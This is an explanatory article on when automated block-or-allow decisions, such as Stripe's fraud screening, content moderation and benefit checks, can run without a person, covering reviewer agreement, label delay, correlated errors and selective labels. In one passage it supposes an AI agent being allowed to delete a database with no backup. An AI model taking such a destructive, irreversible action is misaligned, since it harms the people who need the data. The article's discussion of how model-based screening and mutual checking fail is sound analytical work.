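# When automated block-or-allow decisions can run without a person: conditions, monitoring and exceptions

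## What a block-or-allow system does and what makes a decision suitable for it

A block-or-allow system is software that lets something through or stops it. Payment companies use such systems on card payments, email providers on incoming mail, social networks on posts and welfare agencies on benefit payments. A more recent use is screening the commands of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The system either allows or blocks each case automatically, or sends it to a person for review.

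Organisations build these systems because there are too many cases for people to review, and decisions are needed too quickly. A card payment, for example, has to be approved or declined while the customer waits. But whether a system should act alone depends on the kind of decision and the consequences of an error.

### One card payment

Stripe processes payments for online businesses and screens those payments for fraud with a system called Radar. Radar uses hundreds of facts about a payment, along with data from other businesses in Stripe's network, to give it a score from 0 to 99. By default, a score of 65 to 74 means elevated risk, and 75 or more means high risk.

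Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* gives an example of each result. A payment with a score of 23 goes through. Radar blocks a payment with a score of 92 and never sends it to the card network. A payment with a score of 68 goes into a queue where someone at the shop can look at it. The review band is the range of scores between the two thresholds, which is 65 to 74 in this example.

The protection the band offers depends on the set-up. Radar allows elevated-risk payments by default, and only some price plans let the shop review them. According to Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules*, a payment in the review queue still continues to authorization, so the bank may have approved the charge before anyone at the shop looks at it. The reviewer can still refund the money or hold back the shoes. In other systems, a case sent for review waits for a person, so anyone who counts review as a safeguard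 should find out whether it delays the decision.

Stripe is retiring the rule that blocks at a score of 75. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes the replacement, in which separate models each predict a particular kind of trouble and the thresholds change when the shop picks a setting such as "Maximize protection" or "Maximize revenue". The system still compares a score with a cut-off, but the new settings make it clearer that the shop is trading off fraud against sales.

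When the shoes ship, nobody yet knows whether the payment was fraudulent. If someone stole the card, its owner may notice the charge and dispute it with the bank. Stripe's *Disputes and fraud* explains that the dispute, or chargeback, immediately reverses the payment. It also supplies the label, the recorded verdict on what the case really was. Stripe's *How disputes work* puts the usual limit for opening a dispute at 120 days, with more time in some situations; for a concert ticket, the period starts on the day of the concert. The wait between a decision and its label is called the label delay. A shop that wants a nearly complete count of January's fraud has to wait until the end of May.

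Even then, the count is imperfect. Some banks settle fraud internally and never report it to the card network. Banks also send early fraud warnings, and some of the payments they flag would never have become disputes. A payment that Radar blocked gets no label, because there is no charge to dispute. (Statisticians call labels selective when the decision determines which outcomes can be observed.) Stripe defines its classic risk score as the probability of a fraudulent dispute or an early fraud warning, so the score predicts fraud only as far as those labels capture it.

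Someone also has to monitor the system as a whole. Fraudsters change their methods and customers change their habits, so the relation between scores and outcomes shifts over time. This shift, called drift, makes past evidence less reliable. Stripe deliberately modifies the reported score for a small subset of payments so that it can measure how its models perform. An audit has a similar purpose. It checks randomly chosen cases, including ones the system decided automatically, to measure the error rate.

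Suppose Radar blocked the shoe buyer by mistake. The shop can put the payment on an allow list, which stops Radar from blocking the same card or email address in future but does not retry the blocked payment. The shop has to do this, so a buyer who wants to appeal must first persuade the shop. Appeals and reviews are both exceptions, which are cases that leave the automatic path. A review happens before the decision and an appeal happens after it.

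The scoring can also fail. Stripe's example of a failed risk evaluation shows the payment authorized, with a message that engineers will look into it. A system that allows everything when it fails is called fail-open, and one that blocks everything is called fail-closed. Fail-open is reasonable for a shoe shop but would be a strange choice for a system that guards a production database.

### Right and wrong outcomes

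Leaving review aside, a decision can turn out in four ways. The invented numbers below describe 10,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent, so the base rate (the share of all cases that are in fact harmful or ineligible) is 1%.

| | Payment was fraudulent | Payment was legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| System blocked it | Right block: 80 | False block: 40 |
| System allowed it | False allow: 20 | Right allow: 9,860 |

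A false block stops a legitimate case, and a false allow lets through a harmful or ineligible one. Precision is the share of blocked cases that were harmful or ineligible, which in the table is 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful or ineligible cases that the system blocked, which is 80 out of 100, or 80%.

Overall accuracy is nearly useless for this purpose because almost any system looks accurate when harmful cases are rare. The system in the table is right 99.4% of the time, but a system that allowed every payment would be right 99% of the time.

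Raising precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. Stripe tells card issuers that use its scores that blocking more transactions lets less fraud through but raises the rate of false positives, or false blocks. Better inputs or a better model can improve both precision and recall. Moving the threshold mostly reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, and the right setting depends on how much harm each error does.

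### The four conditions and where they come from

Discussions of when a machine may decide alone tend to settle on four conditions.

- The decision is structured. Before a case arrives, someone has worked out what the possible answers are, what information bears on them and what would make an answer right.
- The decision repeats. Many similar cases come in, so that experience with past ones says something about the next.
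- Outcomes are measurable. Someone can later establish whether a decision was right, by a standard that others would apply in the same way.
- Feedback is strong. Those verdicts come back soon enough, and for enough of the cases, to correct the system.

The conditions about structure and repetition come from the study of management. In 1960 Herbert Simon distinguished programmed decisions, which are repetitive and routine and have a definite procedure for handling them, from nonprogrammed decisions, which are "novel, unstructured and consequential". He regarded the two as ends of a continuum.

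Gorry and Scott Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, adopted the distinction but used the terms "structured" and "unstructured" because they emphasize the character of the problem more than the computer. They also defined it more exactly, using Simon's three phases of problem solving: noticing that a decision is needed, working out possible actions, and choosing among them. A problem is fully structured when explicit rules can handle all three phases. Their example is restocking a warehouse under predictable demand. When stock falls below a set level, a formula gives the quantity to order, and the order goes out. They wrote that much, if not all, of such a decision can be automated.

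The card payment fits this scheme well. Each attempted purchase triggers a decision, the possible actions are fixed, and thresholds on a score determine which one is taken. The score itself fits less well, because it comes from a statistical model that has learned from past payments, and nobody specified in advance how the model should weigh a new combination of facts. *Semi-Structured Decision Processes* (Kaliardos and Hansman, 1999) lists neural networks among the unstructured parts of a decision system, alongside intuition and judgement. So a block-or-allow decision can have a structured question and structured answers, but reach its answer through a much less transparent process.

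The line between structured and unstructured decisions also moves as understanding grows, as Gorry and Scott Morton observed. Deciding when to reorder stock once took the skill of a well-paid middle manager, but by 1971 a formula did it better than most people for standard items. A decision that fails the condition today may pass it later, once people understand it better.

The conditions about outcomes and feedback draw more on psychology. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) examined when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders who judged well under pressure, but they agreed on two requirements. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice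 with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Fire commanders and nurses in intensive care for newborns meet these requirements, but people who pick stocks or forecast distant political events do not, however confident they feel.

*Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) treats regularity and feedback as separate limits. Weather forecasters have both, since they work with reliable cues and learn within a day whether it rained. In one study, when meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Political forecasters lack both, because each situation is close to unique and feedback comes late and is open to argument.

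Plentiful feedback can also mislead. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for identifying typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and his predictions were always right because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next. Hogarth calls an environment "kind" when feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" when it is poor, misleading or missing. For example, a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never learns how the others would have done. Similarly, a payment system that blocks every payment with a high risk score gets no feedback on whether those payments were fraudulent. The paper adds that larger samples might not help when there is a systematic mismatch between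 the cases people learn from and the cases they must predict, so a high volume of decisions might not correct a system's errors.

### What carries over from people to machines

Kahneman and Klein were writing about human intuition, and their requirements do not transfer to software unchanged.

The requirement for a highly regular environment relaxes most when an algorithm replaces a person. People need strong cues, but an algorithm can use weak ones, because statistical analysis is better at finding them and the algorithm applies them consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared expert judgement with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein also say algorithms should replace people in approving personal loans,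 where defaults are rare and hard to foresee, because human judges struggle under those conditions.

In such noisy tasks, the algorithms were wrong less often than the experts, but they were still often wrong. Outperforming a loan officer is a reason to prefer the algorithm to the loan officer, but it doesn't settle whether the algorithm is accurate enough to act without a person checking its decisions.

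Quick feedback is also somewhat less important for an automated system than for a person. A person who learns in May how a January decision turned out has probably forgotten the details, but a computer can store the inputs and match them to the label whenever it arrives. Delay still does harm, because a badly set threshold keeps producing the same error until the labels come in.

Other requirements still apply unchanged. Kahneman and Klein list the requirements for building and using an algorithm: confidence in the choice of variables, a reliable and measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. Apart from the point about cost, this list is close to the four conditions, with protection against drift added. It omits feedback, but they also call for human supervision and continuous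 monitoring of algorithms, which would provide it. They concede that this supervision is hard to sustain because people become passive and less vigilant once an algorithm makes the decisions.

Automated systems may entirely lack the ability to recognise that a situation is abnormal, which Kahneman and Klein regard as a mark of real expertise. A good physician notices when a patient fits no familiar pattern and investigates further. A scoring model returns a number for a bizarre case just as it does for an ordinary one, unless its builders have added a separate check for unusual cases.

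### Why the four conditions are not enough

Meeting the four conditions lets an organisation find out how good its system is, but doesn't guarantee that the system is any good. Predicting the toss of a fair coin meets all four, because the task is structured and repeatable, the outcome is indisputable and the feedback is instant. Yet no system can be right more than half the time in the long run.

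A very accurate system can also be unfit to act alone if its rare errors cause serious harm. At one error in 10,000, a system that handles a million cases a day makes 100 errors a day. A customer whose shoe purchase is wrongly declined can try another card, but if the errors stop benefit payments, 100 households may be short of rent, and a correction next month will not undo an eviction. Fast feedback does not make such errors reversible. If a system wrongly allows an AI agent to delete a database that has no backup, the mistake may be clear within seconds, but the people who needed the data have still lost it.

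Simon's original definition included importance among the reasons for treating a decision as nonprogrammed, since a decision may be "so important that it deserves a custom-tailored treatment". Gorry and Scott Morton later renamed these decisions "unstructured", a term that leaves out importance, so a checklist based only on structure leaves it out too.

*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), sorts decisions by ambiguity, meaning how clearly the data determine the answer, and separately by risk, meaning how much harm a wrong decision does and how hard it is to reverse. High-ambiguity decisions are "exploratory" when the risk is low and "strategic" when it is high. Decisions that meet the four conditions will mostly have low ambiguity. Among these, the briefing distinguishes "routine" decisions, which a company can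 automate, from "consequential" ones, which are just as well defined but more harmful to get wrong.

MIT CISR allows automated systems to make consequential decisions. Its example is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that was running more than fifty AI agents in early 2026. Some of them act on customers' behalf, for instance by upgrading a plan. The company allowed this within limits its leaders set beforehand, including that it could never get a customer's price wrong. It introduces agents to small groups of customers first, and each agent has a named owner in the business who is accountable for the results.

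Ivanov (2022), in *Automated decision-making*, is more restrictive. The paper compares decisions made with a person in, on or out of the loop. In common usage, a person "in the loop" takes part in each decision, a person "on the loop" supervises and can step in, and with the person "out of the loop" the machine acts alone. Ivanov finds the last most suitable for quick, standardised and frequent decisions in a well-defined context where a wrong decision has minor consequences. On that view, serious consequences weigh against full autonomy even when the other conditions are met.

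Neither source has the evidence to settle the disagreement. The MIT CISR matrix is based on thirty interviews with executives at nine companies, and the briefing does not compare error rates between companies that use the matrix and companies that don't. Ivanov's paper is conceptual. Still, much of the disagreement goes away if we separate the size of the harm from whether it can be undone, which MIT CISR combines on a single axis. A wrongly upgraded phone plan may annoy the customer a good deal, but the company can reverse it and refund the difference, so limits and a responsible owner are a plausible safeguard. They help much less with a deleted database or an eviction, because the owner learns of the error too late to correct it. Ivanov's caution is the better guide when harm is both severe and irreversible.

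Severity is therefore a fifth consideration alongside the four conditions, and it has to be assessed separately for blocking and allowing. In a system that screens an AI agent's commands, a false block usually causes some delay, while a false allow may destroy data. With benefit payments, a false block is often the more serious error, because the agency may be able to recover an overpayment but cannot undo a month that a family has spent without money. An organisation could reasonably let the first system block commands and the second allow payments automatically, and have a person decide whether to allow a command or block a payment.

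## Checking that the decision is structured and repeated

Before it builds or buys a system, an organisation can use past cases to test whether the decision is structured and repeated. To test for structure, it needs a sample of those cases, a few trained reviewers and the written rule. Counting cases can be a badly misleading test of repetition, even though it looks easier than testing for structure.

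### Reviewer agreement

The basic test of structure is whether trained people reach the same verdict. Two or more reviewers independently decide every case from the same record the system would have. If they often disagree, the rule and the record do not determine a single answer for the system to reproduce.

The percentage of matching verdicts is a poor measure when one verdict is rare. Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 posts for scams.

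| | Reviewer B: scam | Reviewer B: not a scam |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: scam | 5 | 15 |
| Reviewer A: not a scam | 15 | 965 |

They agree on 970 posts, or 97%. But each of them flagged only 2% of the posts, and two people who flagged 2% at random would agree on 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.08% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved:

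kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.23

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The score is low because the two reviewers agreed on only 5 of the 35 posts that either of them flagged. If each reviewer had flagged half the posts, the same 97% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.94.

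Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, ran this test on 540,000 tweets, with three trained native speakers judging each one. They used Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more reviewers. Averaged over eight languages, agreement was higher on whether a tweet contained adult content (0.71) than on whether it was hateful, merely offensive or neutral (0.47). But in separate samples from four English-speaking countries, agreement on adult content averaged 0.53, slightly below the 0.57 for hate.

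The results for scams were similar to those in the invented example, with raw agreement above 97% and an average kappa of 0.25 across languages. The annotators saw only the text of each tweet, but to recognize a scam they probably often needed to know who had posted the offer or where its link led.

*PoliTok-DE* (2025), a dataset of political TikTok posts, reports that the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff recommended an agreement score of 0.80 in general and at least 0.66 for tentative conclusions. His measure, alpha, also corrects for chance. These thresholds are conventions for research, not for automatic blocking, but a decision that scores below 0.66 is a weak candidate for full automation.

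A low score can also come from a bad guideline or untrained reviewers. To fix this, the reviewers can discuss the cases they disagreed on, rewrite the guideline and repeat the test on fresh cases. The *PoliTok-DE* annotators held repeated discussions and revised their instructions, but they still agreed too little on the labels for intolerance. If agreement stays low after such revisions, the decision itself is probably causing the disagreement.

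Agreement also depends on the choice of reviewers. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which covers arguments with an unstated premise, alpha ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 on the same task under the same guidelines, depending mostly on who was on the team. Two reviewers who happen to think alike can make a contested decision look settled, so it is safer to use several. The sample also needs enough cases that receive the rarer verdict. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) warns that with 100 texts and few positive labels, changing a single label can shift alpha dramatically.

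### Facts missing from the record

Reviewers can also agree and be wrong together when the record leaves out the fact that matters. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two patients, one recovering and one declining, whose data at some moment are identical. A model that sees only that moment gives both the same prediction, although the first is ready to go home and the second will soon need critical care. Two doctors who saw only that snapshot might well agree, and their kappa would be high.

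An organisation can test whether the record contains enough information by having reviewers decide cases from the record alone. It then shows them whatever else it could find out, for instance by phoning the claimant, and counts the verdicts that change. If many do, the system needs another input, and a better model will not help. The UK tax authority, HMRC, had this problem when it stopped child benefit using travel data that missed some families' return journeys.

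The record must also be the one that existed at the time of the decision. Sokol and colleagues note that medical models commonly treat a test result as available when the sample is taken, although it arrives later with the lab report. Similarly, a payment record that a reviewer opens in June may show a dispute from March that nobody could have seen when the payment went through in January.

### Rules that end in "it depends"

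Someone should also try to write the rule down in full, replacing each "it depends" with what the decision depends on. "Stop the payment if the claimant has left the country" depends on how long they have been away, which is workable if the rule sets a number of weeks and the record holds the dates. "Remove the post if it is disrespectful" depends on tone, context and who is speaking, and defining those tends to introduce new terms that people can dispute.

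*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers took 56 principles from the written constitution that Anthropic uses to guide its Claude models, and asked five other language models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. On 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. On the principle that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them.

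He and colleagues used a language model to reword five of the principles until twelve ways of reading each one gave nearly the same verdicts. One of the five began as a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty, and ended as a duty not to "promote or condone" them. The new version is easier to check, because a response that doesn't mention torture now complies. It is also arguably a different rule, although most of the people who compared the versions saw no substantial shift in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent verdicts may not match what the rule-maker intended, so anyone who rewords a rule to raise agreement should ask its owner whether it is still the rule they wanted.

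### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Disagreement among reviewers also makes a system's accuracy harder to measure. For many decisions, the "correct" answer is the majority verdict of some reviewers. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models this as a biased coin. If 60% of experts give the majority answer on each case, an equally good expert will match it 60% of the time and so score 60% for accuracy. That expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of getting at least 80 out of 100 cases right, compared with a 99% chance at 90% consensus. Someone who guesses at random on yes-or-no questions scores about 50% at either level of consensus, so on contested cases the expert and the guesser get similar scores.

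Five radiologists supplied the reference answers for a set of chest X-rays, and three others were tested against them. The three averaged 95% accuracy on images where the five had agreed unanimously and 63% where the five had split three to two.

Disagreement among reviewers lowers precision more when harm is rare. If 100 of 10,000 posts are harmful by majority verdict, a reviewer who matches the majority 90% of the time catches 90 of them but also flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless posts. Precision is then 90 out of 1,080, or 8%. This assumes that reviewers are equally likely to disagree with the majority on every post. In practice most harmless posts are obvious, so the real figure would be higher, but a system's low precision in such a test may still reflect the reviewers' inconsistency as much as the system's errors.

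Reviewers' rate of agreement limits their average accuracy, even when a true answer exists independently of them. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that, if reviewers tend to be right on the same cases, their average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of their average rate of agreement. (The average rate of agreement counts each reviewer as agreeing perfectly with themselves, which makes little difference in a large panel.) For a large panel that agrees 80% of the time, the limit is about 89%, so at least one in ten individual verdicts is wrong.

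A system can still agree with the majority of reviewers more often than two reviewers agree with each other, because a majority is steadier than any of its members. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of planning by language models, four human experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.42, while the model acting as judge agreed with their majority at 0.54. The second figure is somewhat inflated because it excludes the 26 items, out of 190, on which the experts tied.

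When reviewers disagree about a case, sending it to a senior reviewer produces a single label but does not remove the disagreement. Elangovan and colleagues treat the senior reviewer's ruling as one more expert opinion, since another senior reviewer might have ruled differently. They recommend reporting accuracy separately for each level of reviewer agreement. This is useful here because a system may be fit to act alone on the clear cases, provided it can recognise them, while a person handles the contested ones.

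### Language models that apply a written policy

Automating a decision about free text used to require either fixed rules, such as lists of banned words, or a classifier trained on many labelled examples. A language model can instead apply the written policy directly. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure in which the model receives an instruction, the policy and the post, and returns a probability that the post breaks the policy. The system then compares that probability with a threshold, much as Stripe's Radar does with its risk score.

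Supporters see policy-reading models as a way to automate decisions that were too nuanced before. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends its model for domains that smaller classifiers handle badly, and for developers with too few samples to train a classifier. *CoPE* (2025) describes a small policy-reading model with an F1 score of 91% on its makers' hate speech test, compared with 87% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. Both models scored 84% on an outside test with a differently worded policy.

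Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested several models on posts from the social network Bluesky in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model reached an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation, which combines software and people. Giving the models detailed rules instead of only category names and descriptions roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

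The models can use a long written policy, but these results would not justify letting them block posts without a person. The best model's precision was 0.55, so nearly half of its blocks would have been false. Bluesky's own moderation missed most of the harmful posts but made no false blocks in the sample. Disagreement among the human annotators can't explain much of the models' shortfall, because their agreement was high (kappa of 0.81).

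A model applying an ambiguous policy still has to choose one interpretation, and different models choose different ones. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three leading models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave. Pairs of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.42. Majumdar and colleagues found that when two models disagreed about a Bluesky post, one tended to cite the policy's definition of rudeness and the other an exception to it.

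Tonneau and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 caught a large share of hateful tweets only at very low precision. They argue that performance stays limited at the boundary between hate and non-hate, where even human annotators agree only moderately. OpenAI reports in its *Technical Report* (2025) that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% on a test that required it to classify each text correctly under several policies at once. It adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

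Language models relax one part of the condition. Nobody has to reduce the policy to fixed rules in advance, so a decision can qualify with less drafting. However, the models do not supply a correct answer where trained reviewers disagree. Sometimes the organisation can settle the answer itself. A social network sets its own rules, for example, so it can adopt the model's reading of "rude" as the rule. But a bank cannot make a payment fraudulent by declaring it so, and a welfare agency cannot choose what the law means by "resident".

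### Ten thousand cases and one mistake

How much past cases reveal about the next one depends on whether their errors are independent.

Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and has an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong. It will make about 100 errors, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. Now suppose instead that the system has a 1% chance of misreading a data field in a way that makes all 10,000 decisions wrong. The expected number of errors is still 100, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000. Checking 1,000 of these cases reveals no more than checking one, because the decisions are either all right or all wrong.

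Most systems fall somewhere between these extremes. A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish shows roughly how much correlation matters. If the errors of any two cases have correlation r, n cases provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, 10,000 cases provide as much information as about 99 independent ones.

The same formula applies when several models check each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, mainly on whether one sentence followed from the other, and compared their answers with the majority verdict of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors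 had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

A second model is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, and choosing better models may not fix that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate models were, the more their errors coincided. People seem to err more independently, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.77 among the errors of three language models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

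Reviewers looking for shared errors should count sources as well as cases. A million claims that rely on one data feed are only one test of whether that feed is reliable. Similarly, a thousand spam posts copied from one template count as one test.

A large total can also hide small groups. Suppose 50 of 10,000 benefit claims come from people with an unusual kind of tenancy, and the system wrongly blocks 10 of them. That is 20% of the group, but it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate. A random check of 500 claims would miss all ten errors about 60% of the time. Checking all 50 claims would reveal the false blocks, but not how well the system catches ineligible claims in the group. At a base rate of 1%, the group would be expected to contain only half an ineligible claim. Tonneau and colleagues ran into the same problem when their annotators labeled 45,000 Indonesian tweets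 and found only 84 hateful ones, too few to say much about any particular kind of hate. For groups like these, the decision is not yet a repeated one, whatever the total volume, and a person should keep making it until enough cases build up.

Cases from elsewhere may not count as repeats either. A vendor may have tested its system on millions of cases from other customers whose populations and records differ from the buyer's. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested the model, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients.

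### Adversaries who learn what gets blocked

Fraudsters and spammers deliberately change their behaviour once they learn what the system blocks. This breaks the assumption, made so far, that the system doesn't affect how closely new cases resemble past ones.

*Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a system that responded to scraping on Instagram. Scrapers are automated accounts that harvest other users' information, and like spammers, they can easily keep trying. The system retrained daily and chose whichever response was working best. In March 2023, the platform's engineers added a warning that a suspected bot had to acknowledge before it could load anything more. In a controlled experiment with about 800,000 accounts in each group, the warning cut scraping by 15% over two weeks. The system used the warning 13% of the time.

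A month later, use of the warning had fallen to 4%. Some abusive accounts were resuming traffic almost immediately after it appeared, which suggests that their operators had learned to get past it. Total scraping still fell by 24% over the month, because the system could retrain and switch to other responses. A system with a single fixed rule could not have switched, and the results of its two-week trial would have been out of date within weeks.

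People do not always adapt when a system blocks them. *Who Filters the Filters* (2018) examined EasyList, a public list of rules that ad-blocking software uses, and looked for advertisers who changed their web addresses after a rule began to block them. Some did, but the paper found no statistically significant reaction among advertisers in general, even though anyone could read the rules. Before relying on past cases, a team can check whether the people its system blocks can tell that they were blocked, and how easily they can try again. Someone testing stolen card numbers finds out within seconds and has more numbers to try, so a fraud team should give far more weight to last month's cases than to last year's.

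## Checking that outcomes can be measured and that feedback returns

Past cases and a written rule are enough to test whether a decision is structured and repeated. The other two conditions concern what happens after the decision. An organisation can test them by following a batch of old cases forward to see whether there is an outcome, whether it is the thing that matters or a stand-in for it, how long it takes to arrive, and which cases it arrives for.

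### Outcomes and stand-ins

Some decisions have outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a thief or the owner used a card, or whether a command deleted a database. For other decisions, such as whether a post was hateful, no later event shows the right answer. The only label is a reviewer's verdict, and waiting longer will not improve it.

Even when an outcome exists, organisations often record something close to it instead. Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale* lists four predictions for stolen-card fraud: whether the card is probably stolen, whether the payment will lead to a fraudulent dispute, whether it will trigger an early fraud warning, and whether Stripe believes it is fraudulent even if the bank is unlikely to dispute it. These can differ for the same payment. If a thief buys a coffee with a stolen card and the cardholder never notices, no dispute follows.

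The right label depends on what the shop wants to prevent. Stripe suggests that a very cautious shop could block everything it predicts to be fraud, while one that wants to maximize sales could block only payments likely to end in a fraudulent dispute. For the second shop, letting the stolen coffee through is not an error. Merchants may also use the word "fraud" more loosely than their payment processor does. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, a talk about Stripe's fraud models, Leela Senthil Nathan notes that a merchant may call a charge fraud because it distrusts the customer, even if the charge never turns out to be fraudulent.

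Medicine has the same problem. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that dataset makers highlight labels derived from proxies, and mentions the use of health-care costs to estimate need. Costs can understate need because a patient who can't get to a doctor may be seriously ill but cost very little.

Past enforcement decisions can be a poor substitute for measured outcomes, even though the records already exist. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with company data, includes a task about couriers who steal orders. The company's old risk engine had warned 659 couriers and deactivated 203 of them. According to the benchmark's answer key, 199 of those 203 were thieves, but so were 254 of the 456 left active, so deactivation was good evidence of theft but remaining active was not evidence of honesty. An AI agent trained a model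 on these records that ranked a deactivated courier above one who was not deactivated about 93% of the time. This score measures how well the model reproduces the old engine's decisions, not how well it detects theft, and the engine had missed more than half of the thieves.

Testing a stand-in means establishing the real outcome for a random sample of cases, however slow and expensive that is, and comparing it with the stand-in. The sample should include cases that the stand-in marks as harmless. In the courier example, checking only the deactivated accounts would have suggested that the labels were 98% accurate.

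### Waiting for the label

In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat, who managed a product group at Stripe, described how the company dealt with late disputes. In his example, a team builds a fraud model on 31 December. It trains the model on payments from January to September, tests it on October's payments and ignores payments from the last 60 days, because many disputes about them haven't come in yet. The test data is therefore at least two months old when the model goes into use. A team that didn't wait would count most of December's frauds as legitimate payments and conclude that it had few false allows.

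A team can use an older month whose labels are nearly complete to estimate how long to wait and how many disputes to expect. Suppose 60% of a typical month's disputes arrive within 30 days. If last month's payments have produced 120 disputes after 30 days, the team should expect about 200 in total. These estimates become unreliable if the timing of disputes changes, for instance because a shop starts selling concert tickets months in advance.

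Some labels take much longer. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) tested a method of finding payment fraud on an online platform. At one setting, the method flagged 385 users whom nobody had yet identified as fraudsters, and a strict evaluation on that day would have counted all of them as mistakes. About 15 months later, the researchers checked 20 of them at random. The platform had deactivated all 20, and the case notes were consistent with payment fraud. (A perfect result on 20 cases still leaves room for a true error rate of up to about 14%.)

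Labels that never arrive are harder to deal with than delayed ones, because an organisation can see a delay and automate less until the labels arrive.

### Why blocked cases have no label

Suppose a system blocks every payment that scores above 50. The cardholder isn't charged for a blocked payment, so nobody disputes it, and a blocked fraud leaves the same record as a blocked honest purchase. The team can count its false allows once the disputes come in, but it can't count its false blocks. It also can't calculate precision or recall, because both require the number of blocked payments that were fraudulent.

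This is the problem of selective labels, and it also exists on a national scale. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system Pix, needed a figure for the value of fraud prevented before the money moved. Its makers found none in a 2026 survey by the country's banking federation or in their archive of central bank documents.

Suppose shops complain about blocked customers, and someone proposes raising the threshold from 50 to 70. Past data can't show what would happen, because the system blocked every payment that scored between 50 and 70. Lowering the threshold to 40 would be easy to evaluate, since the payments that scored between 40 and 50 all went through and have labels. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same asymmetry in small loans, where past data show how a stricter system would have done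 but not how a more lenient one would have.

The team can still work out a range for the number of false allows the change will add. If the higher threshold would allow 30,000 payments that the system now blocks, that number is between 0 and 30,000. This range is often too wide to be useful. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that narrows it by randomly assigning cases to two live decision processes, such as two teams of officers with different rules. Each process allows some cases that the other would have stopped, so the team sees more outcomes than it would with one process.

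D'Amour also points out that in lending, the errors a lender can observe reduce its own profits, while the errors it can't observe mostly harm applicants. An organisation that optimises only what it can measure will therefore tend to block too much.

Retraining the model makes the gap worse. In Manapat's account, the team trained a new model a year later with the same features and algorithm, and it did much worse in testing and then in live use. The first model had been blocking most of the fraud it recognised, so those payments had no outcomes and dropped out of the data. The second model therefore learned mainly from the fraud that the first had missed. Senthil Nathan describes such models as starting to "forget" how to detect the fraud that their predecessors blocked. Manapat agrees that fraudsters also adapt, but not enough to explain so large a drop.

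Performative prediction occurs when a model changes the population it is supposed to predict, as a fraud model does when thieves change their methods to get past it. Repeated retraining is known to settle on a stable model if the population doesn't react too strongly and every case gets a label. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that this guarantee fails when only accepted cases get labels. It can fail even if the population doesn't react to the model at all.

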